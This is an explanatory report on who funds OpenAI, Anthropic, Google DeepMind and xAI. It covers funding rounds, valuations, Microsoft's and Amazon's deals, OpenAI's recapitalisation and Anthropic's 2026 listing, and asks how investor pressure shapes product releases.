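# Who funds OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and how investor pressure affects the release of consumer AI

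## What are the four labs, and how does an AI company raise money?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI develop large AI models and offer them to the public as chatbots. Building and running the models costs billions of dollars a year. For most of the labs' history, users have paid only part of this cost, and investors or a parent company have paid the rest. Critics often claim that the need to satisfy these funders changes what the labs release, how long they test it first and how their chatbots treat people.

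Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It released ChatGPT, its main consumer product, in November 2022. It now claims 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying subscribers (Kitson, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, 2026). The company is private, meaning its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its owners include a nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, investment funds and employees.

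Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI staff. Its chatbot is Claude. The company's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, so the public now owns part of it alongside the founders, staff and earlier backers such as Amazon and Google.

Google DeepMind began as DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another Google research group in 2023. The lab builds Gemini, which Google offers as an app and inside its search engine. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the lab outright.

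Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Its chatbot, Grok, is available as an app and on the social network X. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public four months later.

### Why sales do not cover the cost

A lab pays for computing at two stages. The first is training, when thousands of chips run for weeks or months to produce a model, before the lab has anything to sell. The second is serving the model to users, which engineers call inference. Answering each question takes some computing, so the cost of serving rises with use.

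The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers in 2025, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Revenue therefore exceeded the cost of serving customers by about $1.8 billion, but training cost more than twice that. These estimates are based on press reports and were made before Anthropic published its accounts. The balance was similar at OpenAI in 2024, when it spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving customers and another $1 billion on computing for research, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. Much of this money goes on experiments that customers never see. Epoch AI found in the listing documents of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, that the final training runs for their released models used only a minority of their research computing.

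A lab can need outside money even if each of its models is profitable, because it pays to train the next model before that model earns anything. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train this year and earns $2 billion next year, after the cost of serving, for a profit of $1 billion. If the lab spends $5 billion next year on training the successor, it still loses $3 billion that year, which it has to borrow or raise from investors. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) attributes a view of this sort to both Altman and Dario Amodei, who suggest that the models are profitable even though their companies' accounts show losses. On that view, a lab could stop needing outside money by not training a larger successor, but its rivals' models would then overtake its own.

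Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that total spending on computing keeps rising because use grows faster than chips and software become more efficient. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Consumer chatbots add a further difficulty because most users pay nothing but still cost money to serve. By OpenAI's figures, more than nine in ten of its weekly users have no paid subscription.

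### Rounds, valuations and dilution

A young company usually raises money by selling newly created shares. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2024), defines a funding round as a company raising money from investors on the same or similar terms within a specific period. In a venture round, the buyers are mainly venture capital funds, which pool other people's money, buy stakes in young companies and hold them for years. The funds hope to profit when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it, so they want one of those events to happen eventually.

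The founders of a hypothetical lab hold all 8 million of its shares. A venture fund pays $20 million for 2 million new shares, or $10 each. The company now has 10 million shares, so at $10 each it is worth $100 million. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash; the pre-money valuation was $80 million. The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 80% even though they sold no shares, an effect called dilution.

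Two years later the lab needs another $100 million. If investors will pay $40 a share, it issues 2.5 million shares, the post-money valuation is $500 million and the founders keep 64%. If investors will pay only $20, it must issue 5 million shares, the post-money valuation is $300 million and the founders keep 53%. Everyone who already owns shares, including employees, gains from a high price in the next round, so the lab has a reason to look as promising as possible when the round opens.

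If a company needs cash before it can agree on a share price with investors, it can issue a convertible note. This is a loan that turns into shares later, typically when the next funding round sets a price.

A valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. It is not an appraisal, and informed people can disagree about it enormously. Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Combs, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026), and the first trades lifted that above $2 trillion. A month earlier, the research firm New Constructs had said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

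Because the labs grow quickly, last year's sales are a poor guide to this year's. Labs therefore like to quote run-rate revenue (or annualised revenue), which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A lab that sold $2 billion of services in November has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it took in only $12 billion over the past twelve months. It will earn $24 billion over the next year only if sales continue at November's level, and the lab decides which sales to count. Kitson reports that critics of OpenAI's latest fundraising complained of ambiguous annualised figures.

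### Investors who are also suppliers

A venture fund wants its stake to gain value, while a strategic investor has other interests too, because it also sells to the lab, buys from it or competes with it. Microsoft is a strategic investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing. According to leaked accounts for 2025, discussed by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Anthropic has several strategic investors. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought shares in the private sale that accompanied its listing, and Alphabet competes with it through Gemini.

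Suppliers also bind the labs through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing power for years ahead. Data centres are expensive and their owners want customers who cannot leave, so a lab must pay much of the price whether or not it uses the capacity. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, most of which it cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives about $800 billion. The three estimates evidently include different things. Even the lowest is nearly a hundred times Anthropic's estimated revenue for 2025, so the company has in effect committed itself to growing very large or continuing to find investors.

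### Going public

In a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company offers its shares to the general public, and they then trade on an exchange. A US company must first register the offering with the SEC. The main part of the registration, filed on Form S-1, is the prospectus, which discloses the company's finances, contracts, governance and risks. A company may submit a confidential draft before the public version. Anthropic (2026) did so on 1 June and said that this gave it "the option to go public". OpenAI announced its own confidential draft a week later. Anthropic's public version followed in October, and Parekh counted 94 pages of risks in it.

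Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the "long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The duty permits directors to put the purpose ahead of profit in a given case but does not specify how much weight each side should have, so two boards could lawfully reach opposite decisions.

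SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic broke that record in November, raising about $81 billion in its public offering, and was raising another $26 billion in a private sale.

OpenAI has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027, and accounts of the reason differ. Kitson, citing the *Financial Times*, blames sceptical investors and pressure from Anthropic's listing. But *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman had already spoken of 2027 in September, two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, and denied that markets were the cause. Anthropic's debut therefore cannot explain the original decision, though it may have made OpenAI's position harder since. Weak investor demand is better documented. In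 September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) also reports that it cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion when interest fell short.

| Lab | Main consumer product | Position in December 2026 | Source of outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Private; expects to list in the first half of 2027 | Private rounds and loans |
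| Anthropic | Claude | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Proceeds of the listing; later sales of shares or debt |
| xAI | Grok | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | SpaceX's budget |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | Part of Google, under the listed company Alphabet | Alphabet's budget |

### What counts as investor pressure

Investor pressure means any reason to act that a lab gets from its funding terms, its need for future funding or its share price, whether or not an investor asks for anything. A chief executive who brings a launch forward to October because a funding round opens in November is under investor pressure in this sense, even if no investor has ever mentioned the product. The pressure can reach a lab through five channels:

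- Contract terms. An investor may promise a sum but hold back part of it, a conditional tranche, until a stated event such as a listing takes place. Compute commitments work more bluntly, since the bills arrive whatever the lab has sold.
- The need for the next round. Kitson describes OpenAI as losing billions of dollars a month and so depending on a constant inflow of capital. A sale of $20 billion at $1.25 trillion would give the new investors less than 2% of the company, so dilution is a minor worry at this size. Running short of cash is a larger one.
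- Board seats and votes. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive, and a large investor may negotiate the right to name a director.
- A parent company's budget. Google DeepMind and xAI do not raise money for themselves. Executives at Alphabet and SpaceX decide how much each lab may spend, and they have shareholders of their own.
- Share price. Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99 on their first day and stood at around $95 by mid-afternoon. A lasting fall would make it dearer to raise money and harder to pay staff in shares.

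OpenAI seems to think going public would constrain it. In June it said that some things it wanted to do are "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but it did not name them. Investors do not always push for speed, and a shareholder who fears lawsuits or a scandal may prefer a later launch.

Other forces could produce the same behaviour. A lab with all the money it wanted would still hurry if a competitor were about to release a better product. A lab may also add features simply because users ask for them and like them. The founders Altman, Musk, Hassabis and the Amodeis all had large ambitions for AI before they had large investors, and some of them would probably release products quickly whoever funded them.

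Separating these causes means asking whether a lab would have decided differently with other funding but the same rivals, users and founders. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence is indirect. A launch shortly before a funding deadline suggests that funding played a part, but labs launch products so often that some launches will fall near a deadline by chance. A contract that ties a payment to the number of users would be much stronger evidence, as would a message from an executive giving the funding round as the reason for a launch date. Comparing labs also helps, because Google DeepMind has the same competitors as OpenAI but does not depend on venture rounds. If both rush out similar products in the same month, competition is the simpler explanation. Funding becomes a more likely one if only the lab that is short of cash does so.

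Competition and investor pressure are the hardest pair to separate, because investors compare the labs with one another. Kitson reports that some investors think Anthropic's listing hurt OpenAI more than any other company. A rival's success can take customers from OpenAI and make its next funding round more expensive, and an executive who speeds up a product in response may not know which concern mattered more.

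## How did OpenAI go from donations to the largest private funding round?

OpenAI's first funders were donors, who received no shares. In December 2015 they pledged $1 billion to the new nonprofit. The founding announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished, listed the donors as Altman, Musk, OpenAI's technology chief Greg Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, the research nonprofit YC Research, and the companies Infosys and Amazon Web Services.

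OpenAI received much less than the $1 billion pledged. In 2024 it said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders had expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the pledge in the first few years, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke a promise. By early 2019, however, they had concluded that the most impressive AI systems were the ones that used the most computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would grow much faster than planned and would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, which donations on the earlier scale could not cover.

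### A company with a limit on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that could take money from investors but that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times their investment.

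TechCrunch gave the example of someone who invests $10 million and reaches the cap at $1 billion. If that stake eventually earns $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit receives the other $2 billion. If it earns only $400 million, the investor keeps all of it, a 40-fold return. A 100-fold cap therefore reduces investors' returns only if the company succeeds on a scale that very few ever have.

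OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It negotiated them with each investor, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". With a cap of eight times the investment, the same $10 million could return at most $80 million. Successful technology investments often return more than that, so investors who accept such a cap give up significant potential profit.

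The investors also signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its statement of mission, ahead of their returns, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI did not promise its investors a product either, and said at the time that it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

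### Microsoft's $13 billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising its technology. The deal covered technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has defined as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as a person. Microsoft was not part of the round with the 100-fold cap, and OpenAI said later investors would have different caps. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. He described licensing as a way to pay for the research.

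Microsoft reportedly added $2 billion in 2021. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft announced a further investment, which news reports put at $10 billion. According to Fortune (2025), it had provided more than $13 billion in all.

In return Microsoft received a capped claim on profits, a share of OpenAI's revenue and a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant. For several years Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and the computing supplier it could not easily leave. Until October 2025 Microsoft had a right of first refusal, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply computing before turning to anyone else. OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with other companies, as GeekWire explains.

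An unusual clause let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, and such a declaration might have allowed it to end or change Microsoft's rights. The clause let OpenAI sell near-term technology without selling the AGI it was founded to build. As the technology improved, the clause also caused friction, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

### Funding that depended on a new structure

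OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a post-money valuation of $157 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. In March 2025 it announced another $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Most of the $40 billion was to come from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group run by Masayoshi Son. Fortune (2025) reports that SoftBank borrowed through Mizuho Bank and other lenders to pay its first instalment.

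Both rounds came with conditions on OpenAI's legal form. Investors reportedly gained the right to take their money back if OpenAI did not free the company from the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. SoftBank could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if the conversion did not happen, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. Few cases of investor pressure are so well documented, because the contract tied a specific sum to the decision, though that decision concerned corporate structure and not any product.

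The investors got part of what they wanted. OpenAI published a restructuring plan in December 2024, under which the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would hold shares in it. Critics objected, and some, including Musk, went to court. In May 2025 OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control but still remove the profit caps. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes OpenAI's explanation that caps had made sense when one organisation seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. That reasoning fits the investors' demands equally well, because a lab that caps profits is at a disadvantage when its rivals offer unlimited ones.

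OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing as chair of OpenAI's board, said that those talks had led to several changes. The conversion replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, a step that companies call a recapitalisation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division at that date:

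| Owner | Share of the company | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The values imply a company worth about $500 billion. Microsoft (2025) said its stake would have been 32.5% without the recent funding rounds, so those rounds diluted it by about a sixth.

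In the earlier example, the investor whose $10 million grew to $3 billion would now keep all $3 billion. The Foundation has given up its claim to everything above the caps and instead receives 26% of any increase in the company's value. It no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps before it benefits, but it may end up with much less if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. The warrant partly offsets this by entitling the Foundation to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

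The change also means that investors, as ordinary shareholders, always have a financial reason to ask for more growth. Under the cap, an investor no longer had that reason after reaching the limit.

### The Microsoft agreement today

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on the day of the recapitalisation and again in April 2026. In return for the first revision, OpenAI ordered an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, about 19 times what Microsoft had invested.

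| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Could end or change if OpenAI declared AGI | Runs to 2032; exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032; not exclusive |
| Cloud services | Microsoft has first refusal on computing | No first refusal; other companies can reach OpenAI's models only through Azure until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
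| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until AGI | Share of revenue to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI alone | OpenAI, if an independent panel agrees | Payments no longer depend on it |

Microsoft (2026) states that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". As late as 27 February 2026, the two companies had said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Simon Willison, a software developer who has tracked the wording, concludes that the April text ended the AGI clause (Willison, 2026). Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

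Neither company published the percentage or the cap. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI pays 20%, and Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion. If both figures are right and the 20% applies to all revenue, OpenAI will reach the cap once it has earned $190 billion in revenue covered by the agreement. After that, it would keep all its revenue. Reuters adds that the cap could strengthen OpenAI's case to investors before a listing. Microsoft also benefits, because an announcement about AGI can no longer affect the payments it receives.

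### The $122 billion round

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $110 billion: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses. The pre-money valuation was $730 billion. More investors joined in March, including Microsoft, the Emirati state-backed fund MGX and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced "$122 billion in committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. Individuals invested more than $3 billion of this through their banks.

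The Information reported the same day that much of the committed money would not reach OpenAI's accounts for some time.

| Investor | Promised | First payment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion by 31 March | $35 billion under conditions; paid in full by 31 July |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion, due by 1 April | Two more instalments, due by October |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | First of three reported instalments | Two more instalments |
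| Others | About $12 billion | OpenAI gave no breakdown | OpenAI gave no breakdown |

Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), published two days before the announcement, reported the plan for Nvidia to pay in three instalments. If these were equal, the three large investors paid about $35 billion at the start and still owed $75 billion.

Unlike the other instalments, Amazon's conditional $35 billion gave OpenAI a reason to go public until Amazon paid it. In its joint announcement with OpenAI, Amazon said only that the money would follow "when certain conditions are met". According to GeekWire's account of Amazon's more specific SEC filings, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a milestone, which the companies redacted in the public copy, was reached. The commitment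 would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' agreement to work together ended.

Several outlets guessed that the hidden milestone was AGI, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also describes it as technological. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire takes as evidence against the AGI guess. But a deal that ends when AGI is reached is different from a payment that becomes due at that point, so his remark does not settle the question.

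Amazon paid early. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, citing a later filing, reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion between the end of June and 31 July. Amazon did not explain the timing. OpenAI had submitted only a confidential draft prospectus by then, and the filed terms put Amazon's deadline at least five business days after a public prospectus, so a listing cannot have forced the payment. Either Amazon chose to pay, OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestone, or the two companies changed the terms.

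OpenAI gave its new investors Amazon and Nvidia business as well as shares. It agreed to spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, and to use two gigawatts of computing capacity built on Amazon's Trainium chips and five gigawatts on Nvidia's systems. (A large nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt.) Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026) mocked the arrangement as a snake eating its tail, because OpenAI would return money to both companies as their customer. Sophia, Sriram and Hu (2026) report that Wall Street had similar worries about "circular" financing. They could not establish whether Nvidia's $30 billion replaced a plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion.

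SoftBank, by contrast, had no chips or cloud service to sell to OpenAI on that scale. Its total investment was due to reach $64.6 billion, for about 13% of the company. At the $840 billion valuation of late February, that stake was worth about $109 billion on paper. But SoftBank planned to finance the new $30 billion initially with short-term loans, and it had sold other holdings, including shares in Nvidia, to pay for its OpenAI stake. An investor with loans to repay has more reason than most to want a stock market listing, because a listing would make it easier to sell shares or borrow against them.

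The new shares total about 14% of the company. If nothing else changed, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, and Microsoft's fell from 27% to about 23%, not counting the shares it bought in this round. OpenAI also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion from a group of banks.

### The harder autumn of 2026

When OpenAI announced its confidential draft prospectus in June, it said it had not decided when to list and that "it may be a while", according to CBS News. By September, six months after its largest funding round, it was asking private investors for money again.

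Demand was weaker this time. In late October OpenAI lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion, and about a week later it cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to about $20 billion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that some investors had cut their commitments as AI shares fell. OpenAI also wanted to finish the round before Anthropic's listing because the two companies draw on similar investors.

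OpenAI did not quite raise the largest private funding round. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed a first $11 billion by 6 November, with SoftBank and MGX taking part. Dina had reported that the deal with the Emirati investors would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in their region. Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to invest. On 2 December, almost two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Kitson said OpenAI was still having serious difficulty reaching $20 billion.

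Kitson reports that some investors thought OpenAI's losses ruled out a valuation comparable to Anthropic's, while others were annoyed that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Advisers to wealthy clients reported an unprecedented lack of interest. OpenAI cannot easily borrow instead, because without an official credit rating it struggles to get affordable loans.

Even so, $1.25 trillion is 47% more than the March valuation and about eight times that of October 2024. Investors from the earlier rounds have made large gains on paper. But OpenAI still has to find buyers at the new price, and some analysts think it may have to accept a lower one.

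OpenAI's sales give it a reasonable case for raising money. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in November that business customers accounted for more than half of that revenue.

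OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, though more slowly than its revenue, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) calculates from figures in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. The adjusted third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it gives $13.5 billion, the figure that Kitson uses.

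Older estimates of OpenAI's losses are harder to reconcile with later figures. Engadget gives a loss of about $5 billion for 2024, an estimated $8 billion for 2025 and a forecast of $14 billion for 2026. But the leaked accounts show costs about $21 billion above revenue in 2025, and adjusted losses reached $21 billion in just two quarters of 2026. The lower figures probably count cash spent, which can differ greatly from an operating loss because, for example, paying staff in shares uses no cash.

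The distinction matters for judging how badly OpenAI needs money. If it were losing cash at the rate of its adjusted operating loss, $11 billion would last about three months and the whole $122 billion less than three years. OpenAI is unlikely to run out soon if its investors have paid what they promised. But according to Sophia and colleagues, it was aiming in February to spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030, and neither its current revenue nor the money raised so far would cover that.

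OpenAI also damaged its credibility with its own revenue figures. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that the company gave investors an annualised figure of about $70 billion in September, then reported about $50 billion in October. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If so, OpenAI had not lost any sales, but investors comparing the two labs during a funding round had seen a figure 40% above the later one.

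Investors now have to judge OpenAI's forecast that its revenue will reach $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. To reach the 2027 figure, it would have to average more than $26 billion a quarter that year, over two and a half times its revenue in its best quarter so far.

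## How did Anthropic raise its money, and from whom?

Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI when it accepted its first $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and they founded Anthropic in early 2021. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, he said the group had strongly believed that AI models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, and that making them safe would take separate work.

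News reports often said instead that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal and OpenAI's move into selling products. Amodei rejected this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI began selling access to in 2020, and that the disagreement was about how to do such things. This is one side's account, given years later. But if the founders believed that progress depended on computing power, they must have known that their own lab would need a lot of money.

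### The first backers and the FTX stake

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both were major donors to causes associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival. Investors who shared that worry had less reason than an ordinary venture fund to want a product quickly.

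Sam Bankman-Fried, another of the movement's large donors, led the $580 million second round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. FTX's stake in Anthropic passed to its bankruptcy estate, which needed cash to repay customers.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at roughly 8% and the proceeds from its sale at $884 million. That sum covers only the first sale, in March 2024, of about two-thirds of the shares. The estate sold the rest later that year for roughly $450 million, bringing the total to more than twice what FTX had paid. If the estate had waited, the stake would have been worth about $30 billion when Anthropic listed, even if later rounds had diluted it to 2%.

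The largest buyer in the first sale was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

### Google and Amazon

Google bought its first stake in Anthropic for about $300 million, in a deal made public in February 2023. It promised up to $2 billion more that October and another $1 billion in early 2025. Amazon followed in September 2023 and had invested $8 billion by the end of 2025, all through convertible notes, according to the SEC filings that Cape Fear Advisors examined. Both companies could offer Anthropic data centres and chips of their own design as well as cash. In return they gained a large customer and could resell Claude through their cloud services while developing competing models.

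In April 2026, Google and Amazon both made much larger offers. Nolan (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, which brings its possible total to the $33 billion that Augment reports.

Amazon's filings describe a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity and closes 30 months after Anthropic goes public. Anthropic can draw on it by issuing convertible notes or, once public, ordinary shares. Cape Fear Advisors' description suggests that this funding depends on how fast Amazon builds computing capacity, and so gives Anthropic no direct reason to release a product sooner.

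### The memo about Gulf money

In July 2025 *WIRED* published extracts from a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. His main reason was that he estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading labs without access to that money.

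He also acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich authoritarian rulers, which he was "not thrilled" about, and that investors might gain influence simply because Anthropic hoped they would invest again. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, since he had argued publicly that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies in AI. He proposed accepting only purely financial investments of limited scope. He still objected to building large data centres in the region, because whoever hosts the hardware has more direct power over it.

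Amodei blamed competition for the choice. He argued that labs that deepened their ties with the Gulf would gain an advantage over the rest, unless some authority stopped every lab from doing so. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

The memo is unusually direct evidence of investor pressure, because a chief executive gave the need for future capital as his reason for changing a policy. But it is not evidence of investor pressure alone, since Anthropic wanted the capital to keep up with its rivals. The memo concerned who could invest in the company and had no direct bearing on what Anthropic released to the public.

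Anthropic soon acted on it. Qatar's state investment fund took part in the next round, in September 2025. The Emirati fund MGX, which also backs OpenAI, co-led the round after that with other investors.

### From $61.5 billion to $965 billion

Anthropic raised $108 billion in three rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, about 20 times the combined total of the earlier rounds in this table.

| Date | Sum raised | Post-money valuation | Lead investors |
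|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 | $450 million | About $4 billion, by press reports | Spark Capital |
| Early 2024 | $750 million | About $18 billion, by press reports | Menlo Ventures |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed |
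| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |

The investors changed as the sums grew. Those in the September round included asset managers such as BlackRock and Baillie Gifford, as well as a large Canadian pension plan (Anthropic, 2025). These institutions manage other people's savings and have a duty to earn a return on them, whatever their views about the dangers of AI.

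In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft was already the largest outside shareholder in OpenAI, whose closest rival is Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy computing from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips.

GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $14 billion at the time of the February round. By May it had reached about $47 billion, according to *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026). The valuation rose more slowly, by about two and a half times, so investors paid about $27 for each dollar of run-rate revenue in February and about $21 in May. The higher valuation came entirely from revenue growth, so a slowdown would threaten it.

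PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion* reports that cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon. The remaining $10 billion matches Google's first payment under its April deal.

Anthropic announced the round on 28 May, the same day it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.8 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investors had already agreed on the price, so the launch could not have affected it, although they may have known the model was coming. Four days later Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus.

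### The listing and the $81 billion question

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November. It planned to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. CNBC reported that large investors placed orders worth about $400 billion, but investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. On 18 November Anthropic increased the offering to 980 million shares and set the price at $83.

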